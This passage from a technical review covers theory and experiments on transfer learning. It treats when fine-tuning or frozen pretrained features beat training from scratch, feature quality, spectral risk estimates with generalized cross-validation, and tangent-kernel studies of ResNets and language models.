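$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{fine-tuned}} = \begin{cases} \mathcal{R}_{\text{scratch}} + (1-\gamma)(1-2\cos\theta) & \gamma \le 1\\ \mathcal{R}_{\text{scratch}} & \gamma > 1 .\end{cases}$$

Gradient descent can change $\beta$ only along directions that occur in the training inputs. In those directions, a fine-tuned network and one trained from scratch end up with the same coefficients, because both fit the same labels. In the remaining directions, the scratch network has coefficients of zero and the fine-tuned one keeps those of $\beta_s$. The error there is $1-\gamma$ for the scratch network and $(1-\gamma)\|\beta_t-\beta_s\|^2 = (1-\gamma)(2-2\cos\theta)$ for the fine-tuned one. The difference is the extra term in the formula. Fine-tuning therefore helps when $\beta_t$ is closer to $\beta_s$ than to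 zero, which happens at angles below 60 degrees, or $\cos\theta > 0.5$.

The table gives the errors for $\sigma = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, computed from the three formulas with $n$ large.

| $\cos\theta$ | Quality $\Pi^*(1)$ | Scratch | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| −0.9 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 1.94 |

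In the first three rows, higher quality goes with lower error for both fine-tuning and frozen transfer. At a quality of 0.36, fine-tuning still has lower error than training from scratch, but frozen transfer has higher error.

The last row is a calculation from the paper's formula, not one of its experiments. Quality is a squared overlap, so it ignores the sign. Frozen transfer ignores it too, because a new head can reverse the answer. The fine-tuned network starts with the old head, which gives almost exactly the opposite of the right answer everywhere. Training corrects this only in the half of the dimensions that the data cover, so the error is nearly twice that of a model that always answers 0.

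Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded network usually replaces the head, as the tomato grower did. If the new head starts at zero, the sign cannot matter, because flipping the sign of every label would only flip the sign of the head. The risk in the last row therefore concerns reusing a whole trained function, for example when a model trained to predict one quantity is adapted to predict a closely related one.

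With twice as many examples as dimensions, the scratch error is 0.04. Fine-tuning from any of these starting points also gives 0.04, because the data now cover every direction and nothing of the pretrained function remains. The frozen errors are still 0.19, 0.64 and 0.84. Which method is better depends on the amount of data as well as on feature quality. Without label noise, the formulas give a lower error for fine-tuning than for frozen features when $\gamma > (1-\cos\theta)/2$, and a higher error when $\gamma$ is below that threshold. At $\cos\theta = 0.6$, the threshold is one example for every five dimensions.

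### When pretraining hurts

When the labels have no noise, the scratch error is $1-\gamma$ and the frozen error is $1-\Pi^*(1)$, so frozen features cause negative transfer once $\gamma$ exceeds $\Pi^*(1)$. For example, with $d = 500$, a feature quality of 0.36 and fewer than 180 examples, frozen features do better than training from scratch. Label noise raises the scratch error more than the frozen error, so at $\sigma = 0.2$ the threshold rises to about 193 examples. If $\sigma$ is above 1, the labels contain more noise than signal, and frozen features do better at every $\gamma$ below 1, whatever the angle.

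Near $\gamma = 1$ there is an exception that Tahir and colleagues call anomalous positive transfer. The scratch error spikes there, and frozen features have lower error even if the tasks are completely unrelated, but only because their error never rises much above 1. When Tahir and colleagues trained the scratch network with a well-chosen weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights during training), the spike and the anomaly disappeared. In any comparison with a scratch baseline, failing to tune the baseline can make pretraining look more helpful than it is.

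Adding a ridge penalty to the new head, the usual treatment for a regression that generalizes badly, makes matters worse here. With penalty strength $\lambda$ and many examples, the error is

$$1 - \frac{1+2\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2}\cos^2\theta ,$$

which rises steadily with $\lambda$. At $\cos\theta = 0.9$ it goes from 0.19 without a penalty to 0.39 at $\lambda = 1$. Ridge regression helps when a model has many weak features that pick up noise. A collapsed network has one strong feature and is missing the others, and shrinking the coefficient of the feature it has cannot bring back the rest.

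### Distances between datasets

Another way to predict transfer is to measure how far apart the two datasets are, with no reference to any network. Tahir and colleagues argue against this. A common measure of the difference between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two tasks with the same inputs and the same label noise, it is $\|f-g\|^2/2\sigma^2$, where $f$ and $g$ are the two target functions and $\|f-g\|^2$ is their average squared difference. Take $g$ to be $f$ multiplied by $-100$. The divergence is enormous, yet any features that express $f$ express $g$ equally well, and a new head only has to learn a different multiple. They prove that for any function in a feature space there is another in the same space at an arbitrarily large divergence. (They claim the same for the Dudley metric, another distance between distributions, but that metric can never exceed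 2, so the claim can't be right as stated.)

In the table, the divergence between source and downstream task is $(1-\cos\theta)/\sigma^2$. It is 2.5 in the first row and 47.5 in the last, although the frozen error is 0.19 in both.

The argument for feature quality is weaker for fine-tuning. In this model, with $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ fixed, the advantage of fine-tuning over scratch training is $(1-\gamma)(2\cos\theta-1)$, which falls linearly as the divergence grows. A distance between the datasets would then rank source tasks perfectly, while feature quality would not distinguish the first row from the last. The distance fails for frozen features because a new head corrects scale and sign, which fine-tuning with the old head does not allow.

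### The same picture with ReLU networks

To test whether any of these results hold in a nonlinear network, Tahir and colleagues used two-layer networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero. The downstream target function was a random network of 100 neurons on 100-dimensional Gaussian inputs. They made the source function by deleting a fraction $\mu$ of those neurons, so a larger $\mu$ means more of the downstream task is new. They trained a student network with 1,000 neurons on the source function with unlimited data, then trained a new head on the downstream function without label noise.

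After pretraining, the student's kernel was nearly identical to the kernel of the source neurons, which is the nonlinear counterpart of being left with one feature. The frozen error again splits into a part that shrinks with more data and a permanent part, which is the share of the target function outside the span of the pretrained features. This share equals 1 minus the target quality with all features included, and it grew steadily with $\mu$.

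Nobody has a formula for the scratch error of such a network, so they measured it and found that it fell roughly as $n^{-1.18}$. They set this curve equal to the permanent part of the frozen error to predict how many examples it takes for transfer to become negative. The prediction agreed well with the measured boundary when $n$ was large. It agreed less well when $n$ was small, as expected, because it leaves out the part of the frozen error that depends on $n$. The prediction therefore combines a theoretical value for the frozen error with a fitted curve for the scratch error. Feature quality alone cannot locate the boundary, because the boundary also depends on how fast the network learns from scratch.

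### What the linear model leaves out

The fine-tuning formula does not depend on the hidden layers. Linear regression started from $\beta_s$ and trained by gradient descent would end up with the same error. In this model, fine-tuning preserves the old function, and the features are only the form in which the network stores it. The formula is thus poor evidence that features determine the outcome of fine-tuning, despite the paper's title. In a nonlinear network, good features could speed up learning in directions that the old function never used.

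A network with a single output also has only one feature, so the order of features, which mattered so much in the comparison of networks A and B, has no role. The eigenvalues have no role either.

The source and target tasks also have the same inputs and differ only in their labels. Other linear models, in which the inputs change between tasks, show that fine-tuning can damage good features. Pretraining always runs to the end in this model, so it can't show when to stop. A different linear model addresses whether too much pretraining can hurt. The model can handle limited source data, which Tahir and colleagues found only moves the break-even point of fine-tuning. With noisy source labels and $\gamma_s > 1$ source examples per dimension, the break-even point is $\cos\theta = \frac12\big(1+\sigma_s^2/(\gamma_s-1)\big)$, where $\sigma_s$ is the source noise. At $\sigma_s = 0.2$, this is 0.52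 for $\gamma_s = 2$ and 0.70 for $\gamma_s = 1.1$.

### Wide networks that keep the other directions

In *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about frozen features. They studied infinitely wide networks, scaled so that the features still change during training, and proved for a linear version that pretraining on unlimited source data never hurts.

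Part of the difference is the baseline. They compare with a linear probe on an untrained network, whose features are random, and Tahir and colleagues compare with training the whole network from scratch. In a linear model without label noise, however, both baselines have an error of $1-\gamma$, so this can't be what separates the two results. (In nonlinear networks the baselines can be far apart, as they were on the staircase functions, and beating random features is then a weak recommendation.)

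The real difference is in the features. After pretraining, the kernel of Lauditi and colleagues' network is

$$K(x,x') = x^T\big(I + \chi\,\beta_s\beta_s^T\big)x' ,$$

with $\beta_s$ again of length 1. The term with $\chi$ makes the source direction stronger, and $I$, the identity matrix, keeps all the other directions at the strength they had before training. For a network with one hidden layer, $\chi = \sqrt{1+r^2}-1$, where $r$ is a setting for how rich the training is. The frozen error is then

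$$\mathcal{R} = (1-\gamma)\left[1 - \frac{2\chi\gamma\cos^2\theta}{1+\chi\gamma} + \frac{\chi^2\gamma^2\cos^2\theta}{(1+\chi\gamma)^2}\right],$$

and the bracket is never above 1. The table compares the two kinds of pretrained network at $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\cos\theta = 0.6$, without label noise.

| Features | $\Pi^*(1)$ | $\Pi^*$, all features | Frozen error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | close to 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
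| Infinite width, $\chi = 1$ | 0.36 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Infinite width, very large $\chi$ | 0.36 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Source direction only | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

The last three networks have the same quality at $k = 1$, but transfer is negative in only one of them. The sign of transfer depends on whether the rest of the target is still available among the weaker features, so the whole curve $\Pi^*(k)$ matters, not just its beginning. Lauditi and colleagues can also reproduce the negative case. When they make the training so rich that the identity part vanishes, their frozen error becomes $1-\cos^2\theta$, in agreement with Tahir and colleagues.

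Their conclusion changes when source data are limited. The pretrained kernel then contains a second strong direction made of noise from the particular source examples, along with terms that mix it with the true direction. If the downstream target overlaps with the noise direction, transfer can become negative once downstream data are plentiful. In the extremely rich case, the single remaining feature is a mixture of signal and noise. With $\gamma_s \le 1$ source examples per dimension, the frozen error is then $1-\gamma_s\cos^2\theta$ if the noise is unrelated to the target. For $\cos\theta = 0.9$, halving $\gamma_s$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the error from 0.19 to about 0.60.

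They also tested nonlinear tasks, using two-layer ReLU networks whose hidden layers kept learning downstream. Pretraining on a linear function of one direction lowered the error on the square of that function. Pretraining on a fifth-degree polynomial gave no benefit for a second-degree one, even though the two polynomials depended on directions with an overlap of 0.8. Lauditi and colleagues attribute this to high-frequency features that the simpler task doesn't need. So the angle between directions is a good summary of how related two tasks are only if the functions along those directions are similar.

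### How rich pretraining should be

A network that keeps only the source feature transfers badly, and one that learns no features has none to transfer, so the best pretraining for frozen transfer should lie in between. Tahir and colleagues tested this with their ReLU networks in a hard case, where the source function had only 10 of the downstream function's 100 neurons. During pretraining, they penalized weights for moving away from their random starting values, using five penalty strengths that included zero. The fully rich network did worse than training from scratch at nearly every downstream sample size, while the best of the five avoided negative transfer at all of them. They chose the best one by its downstream error, so choosing it this way in practice would require held-out labels from the downstream task.

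The best strength also depends on the amount of downstream data. Lauditi and colleagues pretrained a two-layer ReLU network to distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes, then used its frozen kernel on a pair sharing one class with the first. Richer pretraining gave a lower error when there were few downstream examples, but this advantage shrank as examples were added, until the curves for different strengths converged. Their linear theory similarly predicts that, with limited source data, rich pretraining is better when downstream data are scarce and milder pretraining is better otherwise. This fits the rise and fall that Chou and colleagues saw on CIFAR-100.

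These results are for frozen features. For fine-tuning, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* that a fully connected linear network with one output is a poor guide to the effect of richness, because rich and lazy training produce the same kind of solution. They study *diagonal linear networks* instead. In such a network, each input coordinate has its own chain of two weights, and the product of those weights is the coordinate's coefficient (a second chain handles negative coefficients). Rich training produces a function that uses few coordinates, while lazy training spreads the function over many.

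Before fine-tuning, Anguita and colleagues reset the second layer and arranged the weights so that the network's output started at zero. Only the features carry over, and the problem with the sign of the old head does not arise. They proved that fine-tuning then selects, among all functions that fit the downstream data, the one with the lowest total cost, where every coordinate has its own price. The price depends on a number $k_i$. When the starting weights of pretraining are very small, it is approximately

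$$\sqrt{k_i} \approx 2(1+\lambda)\,|\hat\beta_i| + g^2 ,$$

where $\hat\beta_i$ is the coefficient that pretraining gave to coordinate $i$, $g$ is the size of the reset second-layer weights, and $\lambda$, between $-1$ and 1, compares the two layers at the start of pretraining. It is negative when the first layer starts smaller than the second. A larger $k_i$ means a lower price, so pretraining works like a discount on the coordinates it used.

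The discount also affects how many coordinates the network uses. The penalty on a coefficient grows with its square when the coefficient is small compared with $\sqrt{k_i}$, which favors spreading the function over many coordinates, and almost in proportion to it when it is large, which favors using a few. A large discount therefore leads the network to reuse all its pretrained features a little, without selecting among them. With $\lambda$ close to $-1$, the discount is small enough for fine-tuning to select a few coordinates while still favoring the pretrained ones. According to Anguita and colleagues, this is the best setting for a downstream task that needs only some of the pretraining features. For other combinations of tasks, it can be better to ignore pretraining, or to reuse its features without refining them. They found that the same starting scales also affected generalization in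 ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and in Transformers that learned modular arithmetic.

In the diagonal model, $\lambda$ does not affect the function that pretraining learns. Two networks with the same accuracy after pretraining can therefore differ in how well they fine-tune because of a choice made before pretraining.

### Inherited weights that amplify noise

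In the linear network, negative transfer under fine-tuning happens because the pretrained function persists where there are no data. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025) proved in *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer* that the size of the inherited weights can also cause it. They studied two-layer convolutional networks with ReLU activations. Each input has two patches, one with a signal that determines the label and one with random noise. The signal is $u+v_1$ in the source task and $u+v_2$ in the downstream task, so the tasks share $u$. The downstream network inherits a fraction $h$ of its filters from the source network and starts the rest from random values, and all the filters are then trained.

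If $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of source and downstream examples and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ the noise levels of the two tasks, transfer does harm when

$$\frac{\|u+v_2\|^2}{\|u\|^2} \;\ge\; \frac{h\,N_1\,\sigma_2^2}{N_2\,\sigma_1^2} \;\ge\; C$$

for a large enough constant $C$. The left side is large when the shared signal is a small part of the downstream signal. The middle is large when the source network had plenty of clean data and passed on many of its filters. Such filters have grown large. Since they respond to hardly anything in the downstream signal, their size mostly magnifies the downstream noise, which the network then memorizes.

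In this theory, more source data improves the downstream network when the shared signal is strong, but makes the condition for harmful transfer easier to meet when the signal is weak. In simulations with 1,000 source examples, 100 downstream examples and no shared signal, networks with inherited filters had lower test accuracy than networks trained from scratch.

The experiments on real images support only the part of the theory that predicts when transfer helps. Yuan and colleagues took two CIFAR-10 classes as the downstream task and pretrained a ResNet-101 on other classes. A ResNet-34 that inherited some of the ResNet-101's parameters reached 94.2% accuracy with four source classes and 97.2% with eight, against 90.8% from scratch. On CIFAR-100 the corresponding figures were 71.0% and 80.4%, against 68.4%. Transfer did better than training from scratch in all of their comparisons of this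 kind, which is unsurprising when the source and downstream classes come from the same collection of photographs. The theory covers only shallow networks, and applying its condition to real images would require knowing how much of the signal the two tasks share.

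## Predicting the accuracy of frozen ResNet features from their spectrum

Unlike the linear network, real networks have no exact formula for transfer error. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, tested whether the theory of regression on fixed features still predicts test error when the features come from ResNets with up to 44 million parameters. For a given network, the theory predicts test error very accurately as the amount of data and the ridge penalty change. They did not test whether the theory can be used to choose between pretrained networks. Regression on the networks' last-layer features had about twice the error of fine-tuning.

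### The omniscient risk estimate

Take a feature map $\Phi$ with eigenvectors $u_i$ and eigenvalues $\rho_i$, as before, and suppose the correct label is $\beta^T\Phi(x)$ for some unknown weight vector $\beta$. Ridge regression on $N$ examples with penalty $\lambda$ then has an expected squared error on new inputs of approximately

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{omni}} = \frac{\partial\kappa}{\partial\lambda}\,\sum_i \rho_i\,(\beta^Tu_i)^2\left(\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+\rho_i}\right)^2, \qquad 1 = \frac{\lambda}{\kappa} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\frac{\rho_i}{\kappa+\rho_i}.$$

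Wei and colleagues call this the *omniscient risk estimate*, because it needs the true eigenvalues and the true target, which nobody has.

The *alignment coefficient* $(\beta^Tu_i)^2$ is the squared weight of the correct function on direction $u_i$. Multiplying it by $\rho_i$ gives the squared overlap between feature $i$ and the target, the quantity that $\Pi^*(k)$ sums. The factor $\kappa/(\kappa+\rho_i)$ is the fraction of the coefficient on feature $i$ that the regression fails to learn. The regression therefore mostly learns features with eigenvalues well above the *effective regularization* $\kappa$ and mostly misses those well below it. The prefactor $\partial\kappa/\partial\lambda$ is at least 1 and accounts for the variation between random training sets, which the earlier arithmetic for networks A and B left out.

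The second equation determines $\kappa$. Its sum counts roughly how many features the regression has learned. If that number is small compared with $N$, then $\kappa$ is close to the penalty $\lambda$. As it approaches $N$, $\kappa$ rises far above $\lambda$, so a shortage of examples acts like a stronger penalty. (This $\kappa$ is the one in the earlier example divided by the number of examples, so 0.3 becomes 0.03.)

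For networks A and B with ten examples, $\kappa = 0.03$ corresponds to a penalty of $\lambda = 0.024$. The regression effectively learns about two features, and $\partial\kappa/\partial\lambda$ is 1.19.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | |
| Share of the feature's power not learned | 0.001 | 0.053 | 0.56 | 0.94 | |
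| A: alignment coefficient | 0.7 | 2 | 5 | 50 | |
| A: contribution to the error | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.033 | 0.056 | 0.10 |
| B: alignment coefficient | 0.05 | 0.5 | 20 | 700 | |
| B: contribution to the error | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.134 | 0.780 | 0.92 |

B needs a squared weight of 700 on its weakest feature, and ten examples are nowhere near enough to justify that.

If B's eigenvalues change to 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 while its squared overlaps, the penalty and the number of examples stay the same, its $\Pi^*(k)$ curve doesn't change, but its error drops from 0.92 to 0.06 because the fourth feature is now strong enough to learn. Slower eigenvalue decay does little harm here only because there are four features. With 1,000 equally strong features and ten examples, regression could learn about 1% of each.

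### The tangent kernel of a pretrained network

Wei and colleagues mostly used many more features than the penultimate layer provides. They took a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, replaced its output layer with a random one, and represented each image by the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights. The kernel built from these gradients is the *empirical neural tangent kernel*, which is the tangent kernel above computed at pretrained weights in a network of ordinary width. Regression with this kernel gives the same result as lazy fine-tuning.

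The gradient for the last layer's weights is the list of penultimate activations. Tangent features therefore include everything a linear probe can use, plus a contribution from each earlier layer.

Storing the gradients directly is impractical. For Food-101, a dataset of meal photographs, they would fill a table with 75,750 rows and 44 million columns. Regression only needs the similarities between pairs of images, so a 75,750 × 75,750 matrix is enough. The random output layer gives each class the same kernel on average, which separates the problem into one regression per class.

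Many bounds on test error from older theories of generalization grow with $\|\hat\beta\|/\sqrt{N}$, the length of the learned weight vector divided by the square root of the sample size. But when Wei and colleagues added Fashion-MNIST clothing images to a regression on a random ResNet-18's tangent features, this ratio rose while the test error fell. The sample eigenvalues also estimated the true ones poorly. Estimates from different numbers of CIFAR-100 images gave visibly different curves, so one cannot simply insert them into the omniscient formula.

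### Generalized cross-validation

There is a way around the unknown quantities. In 1978 Craven and Wahba introduced *generalized cross-validation* (GCV), which multiplies the training error by a correction:

$$\text{GCV}_\lambda = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\hat\rho_i}\right)^{-2}\times\ \text{training error},$$

where $\hat\rho_i$ are the eigenvalues estimated from the training inputs. The correction is approximately $(\kappa/\lambda)^2$. In the four-feature example it is 1.57, so if A's training error is 0.065, GCV predicts a test error of 0.10. As the penalty goes to zero, the training error vanishes and the correction grows without limit, but their product stays finite.

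Wei and colleagues compared GCV with the measured test error over a wide range of sample sizes and penalties, using five combinations of network and dataset. Four had pretrained ResNets and one had a random ResNet-18. The error was the squared error summed over the classes, on a scale where always predicting zero gives at most 1. More than 90% of the predictions were within 0.09 of the true error in both absolute and relative terms. The predictions were nearly perfect when $N\lambda$ was large and deviated slightly from the true error when it was small.

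| Predictor | Correlation with test error, across the five cases |
|---|---|
| GCV | 0.979 to 0.999 |
| Eigenvalues only | 0.080 to 0.977 |
| Length of the weight vector | −0.786 to −0.483 |

Wei and colleagues fitted the eigenvalue-only predictor's two free parameters to the test errors, which gave it an unfair advantage, but it still did much worse than GCV. The correlation between the length of the weight vector and the test error had the wrong sign every time. GCV also worked well for regression on last-layer activations, which is the usual setting for transfer with frozen features.

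Wei and colleagues explain GCV's accuracy using a hypothesis from random matrix theory that, in a suitable sense, $\lambda(\hat\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1} \approx \kappa(\Sigma+\kappa I)^{-1}$, where $\hat\Sigma$ and $\Sigma$ are the sample and true second-moment matrices of the features. Under that hypothesis, the gap between GCV and the true error is at most about $1/(\lambda\sqrt{N})$. Mathematicians have proved the hypothesis for Gaussian features and some others, but for ResNet features Wei and colleagues could only check that some of its consequences hold. The bound is also uninformative when $\lambda$ is about $1/N$, which they describe as a natural choice, so only the experiments support GCV there.

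The theory assumes noiseless labels, but it can also account for noise by treating it as an extra feature that is extremely weak and has an enormous weight in the target. No regression could distinguish the two when there are more features than examples.

With GCV, the tomato grower can use all 500 photographs for both the regression and the error estimate, without holding any out. GCV would not have detected the code in the encoded MNIST images, though, because it assumes that new data resemble the training data. The correlations in the table are across sample sizes and penalties for one network at a time, so they do not show how well GCV ranks pretrained networks with similar errors.

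### Slower eigenvalue decay, better alignment

Wei and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of a pretrained ResNet's tangent kernel fell more slowly than those of a random network's on every dataset they tried, yet the pretrained features generalized better. This contradicts the common view that pretraining helps by compressing images into a few dimensions, which would make the eigenvalues fall faster.

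To separate the two effects, they modeled the eigenvalues as proportional to $i^{-1-\gamma}$ and the alignment coefficients as proportional to $i^{-\delta}$. A larger $\gamma$ means faster eigenvalue decay, and a larger $\delta$ means better alignment. For noiseless data and a well-chosen penalty, the test error should then fall as $N^{-(\gamma+\delta)}$. They estimated both exponents from quantities that converge faster than the sample eigenvalues.

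| Data and network | Decay $\gamma$ | Alignment $\delta$ | Predicted rate $\gamma+\delta$ | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18, random | 0.657 | −0.462 | 0.195 | 0.166 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18, pretrained | 0.353 | −0.149 | 0.204 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, random | 0.535 | −0.468 | 0.066 | 0.059 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, pretrained | 0.270 | −0.089 | 0.181 | 0.162 |
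| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34, random | 0.482 | −0.466 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34, pretrained | 0.257 | −0.128 | 0.128 | 0.124 |

On CIFAR-100, ten times as much data lowers the random network's squared error by about 3% and the pretrained network's by about 25%. On Fashion-MNIST, whose gray clothing pictures look little like ImageNet photographs, pretraining hardly changes the rate. (For a pretrained ResNet-101 on Food-101 the predicted rate is 0.087. The paper gives the measured rate as 0.099 in one table and 0.985 in another, and the second is probably a misprint.)

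The model of Wei and colleagues links directly to feature quality, although they don't put it this way. In it, the squared overlap of feature $i$ with the target is proportional to $i^{-1-\gamma-\delta}$, so the share of the target that the top $k$ features miss, $1-\Pi^*(k)$, falls as $k^{-(\gamma+\delta)}$. The error after $N$ examples falls at the same rate as the share that the top $N$ features miss. On CIFAR-100 that share shrinks very slowly, even for pretrained features.

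This doesn't contradict neural collapse, which concerns penultimate-layer activations on the source task's training images. The exponents describe gradients from all layers on images from a different dataset.

Any comparison of pretrained with random features depends on the penalty, which Wei and colleagues tuned separately at each sample size. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, the activations of untrained image networks had 14 to 29 times less total variance than those of pretrained ones, so the same penalty constrained their probes much more. A probe on an untrained DINOv3, a vision transformer, explained 33% of the variance with a fixed penalty and 66% with a tuned one, compared with 88% and 91% for the pretrained version.

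### Tests on more networks and on language models

The 2022 experiments covered a handful of ResNets. The broadest later test of the formula across networks comes from neuroscience. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, used activations from 516 stages of 32 vision networks to predict responses in four areas of the visual cortex. The theoretical error matched the measured error with an $R^2$ of 0.97 in the two higher areas and 0.90 in the two lower ones. They also found that trained networks do better than untrained ones because of alignment. The formula was omniscient in this test too, since they computed the alignment from all the responses, including those the regression had to predict. It can therefore explain why one network predicts better than another, but it could not have identified the better network in advance.

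*Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull et al., 2025) removes the need for some of that knowledge. It approximates a kernel's eigenvalues by products of the eigenvalues of the image covariance, and the kernel's eigenfunctions by Hermite polynomials, which suit Gaussian data. By decomposing the labels into those polynomials, it predicts learning curves on real image datasets without building a kernel matrix. The method applies to kernels that treat all input directions alike. Pretraining destroys that symmetry, so the method doesn't carry over to a pretrained ResNet.

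For language models, the recent tests rely mainly on eigenvalues. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters, using LoRA. This method freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Before training, they computed the tangent kernel on 32 examples and took its condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue after adding a small constant to both. A low condition number should mean easier fine-tuning.

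With the choice of trained weights fixed, the condition number ranked four text tasks correctly. Its values were 10, 39, 451 and 2,320, and the accuracies after fine-tuning were 89.5%, 88.2%, 83.6% and 73.3%. It did not help choose which weights to train on a given task. For IMDb movie reviews, two choices had condition numbers of 10 and 5,899 but accuracies of 89.49% and 89.50%. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues attribute this to the added constant, which they held fixed although it should change with the number and kind of trained weights. A deeper problem is that the condition number ignores the labels, so shuffling them would ruin the accuracy but leave the condition number unchanged.

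Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization*, did something similar with the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. They fitted a power law $k^{-2b}$ to the eigenvalues of its tangent kernel, using 100 examples per task, and predicted that tasks with faster decay need less data. This gave the right order for three regression tasks and for three classification tasks. In classification, Amazon reviews had $b = 0.62$, and the model needed fewer than 500 examples to get close to its best accuracy. The model learned slowest on RTE, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, which had $b = 0.51$.

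Their theory predicts the size of the effect less well. It gives an error proportional to $N^{-2b/(2b+1)}$, so going from 100 to 1,000 examples should cut the error to 28% of its value for $b = 0.62$ and to 31% for $b = 0.51$. This difference is too small to explain the gap between the two learning curves, and alignment is the obvious missing factor. Their proof also assumes that the difference between the pretrained function and the target has a finite length in the kernel's function space, but Wei and colleagues found targets on images whose length was effectively infinite.

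Both language-model studies are consistent with the finding that the spectra of pretrained features decay more slowly, because they compare tasks for one model, while Wei and colleagues compared a pretrained network with a random one on the same task. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) is closer to the practical choice because it compares two versions of the same pretrained network by the geometry of their penultimate features. It predicts that the version with the higher effective dimension and a higher score on a second geometric measure will do better on a new dataset with a linear probe. It makes no prediction if the differences are within the measurement error. These measures were much better predictors than accuracy on the original data.

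### What the last layer misses

Wei and colleagues also measured how often each way of reusing a pretrained ResNet misclassified test images.

| Dataset | Pretrained network | Last layer only | Tangent kernel | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 14.0% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 33.9% | 19.0% | 15.9% |
| Flowers-102 | ResNet-50 | 9.7% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Food-101 | ResNet-101 | 33.7% | 21.3% | 15.3% |

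Regression on last-layer activations made between 1.7 and 3.3 times as many errors as fine-tuning. Regression with the tangent kernel closed two thirds to five sixths of that gap without changing any features. Most of the gain from fine-tuning was therefore already available, in linear form, in the earlier layers of the pretrained network. $\Pi^*$ computed on the penultimate layer does not measure this part of the gain.

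Last-layer quality can also rank the pairs in the wrong order. The last layer had its lowest error on Flowers-102, but fine-tuning had its lowest on CIFAR-10. Because there are only four pairs, each with a different network, this example does not show how often last-layer quality would mislead someone choosing between networks for one dataset.

*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) found a similar difference in the small language model Gemma-3-270M. The leading directions of the model's tangent kernel matched grammatical categories, such as parts of speech, better than the principal components of its activations did.

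The remaining gap between the tangent kernel and fine-tuning arises at least partly because features change during fine-tuning. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) tracked BERT-small, another small language model, as it learned to classify 1,024 movie reviews. The kernel's alignment with the labels grew during training, and a kernel fixed at the start lacks that improvement.

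### How many features are enough

If the strongest features carry most of the target, frozen transfer should work without the rest. *Supervised Dimensionality Reduction Revisited* (Kumar, Karhana et al., 2026) tested this on six pretrained image networks. It reduced the last-layer activations to $C-1$ numbers for a task with $C$ classes, using principal component analysis (PCA) or linear discriminant analysis (LDA), then trained a logistic regression. PCA keeps the directions with the largest variance, which are the strongest features apart from the constant. LDA uses the labels to keep the directions that spread the class averages furthest apart relative to the spread within each class.

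| Network | Activations | CIFAR-100: all | 99 by PCA | 99 by LDA | CUB-200: all | 199 by PCA | 199 by LDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 62.9% | 65.1% | 67.0% | 62.9% | 55.4% | 57.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 72.1% | 69.3% | 72.3% | 64.5% | 54.7% | 57.3% |
| DINOv2 | 384 | 80.7% | 80.6% | 82.4% | 87.7% | 85.6% | 85.6% |

DINOv2 is a vision transformer pretrained without labels, and CUB-200 is a set of photographs of 200 bird species. On CIFAR-100 and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 everyday categories, LDA matched or beat the full set of activations in 11 of 12 cases, by up to 4.5 percentage points. On CUB-200, LDA was worse than the full set for all six networks, by 2.1 to 7.1 points. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a few directions can separate coarse categories but lose the small details that distinguish similar species.

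The birds may be hard for LDA mostly because CUB-200 has only about 30 training images per species, against 500 per class in the other two datasets. With so few images, LDA can choose the wrong directions. I doubt the number of directions is the problem, because a linear classifier's decision depends only on differences between its $C$ scores, and those differences involve at most $C-1$ directions. Even the best classifier on all 2,048 activations therefore uses at most 199 directions on the bird task. Kumar and colleagues' experiments also suggest that LDA suffers when images are scarce. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training set, about 50 images per class, LDA was 3.0 points worse than the full activations on ResNet-18 and 3.9 points worse on ResNet-50.

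The gains on the coarse datasets call for similar caution. LDA only recombines activations linearly, so it can make a good linear classifier easier to find but can't make new ones possible. Kumar and colleagues used the same logistic regression penalty throughout, and tuning it for the full activations might recover some of the difference.

On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose steadily for both methods as the number of directions increased from 5 to 99, and LDA was ahead throughout. So even on a task with coarse classes, no small set of strong features was enough, which fits the slow power law that Wei and colleagues measured on the same dataset.

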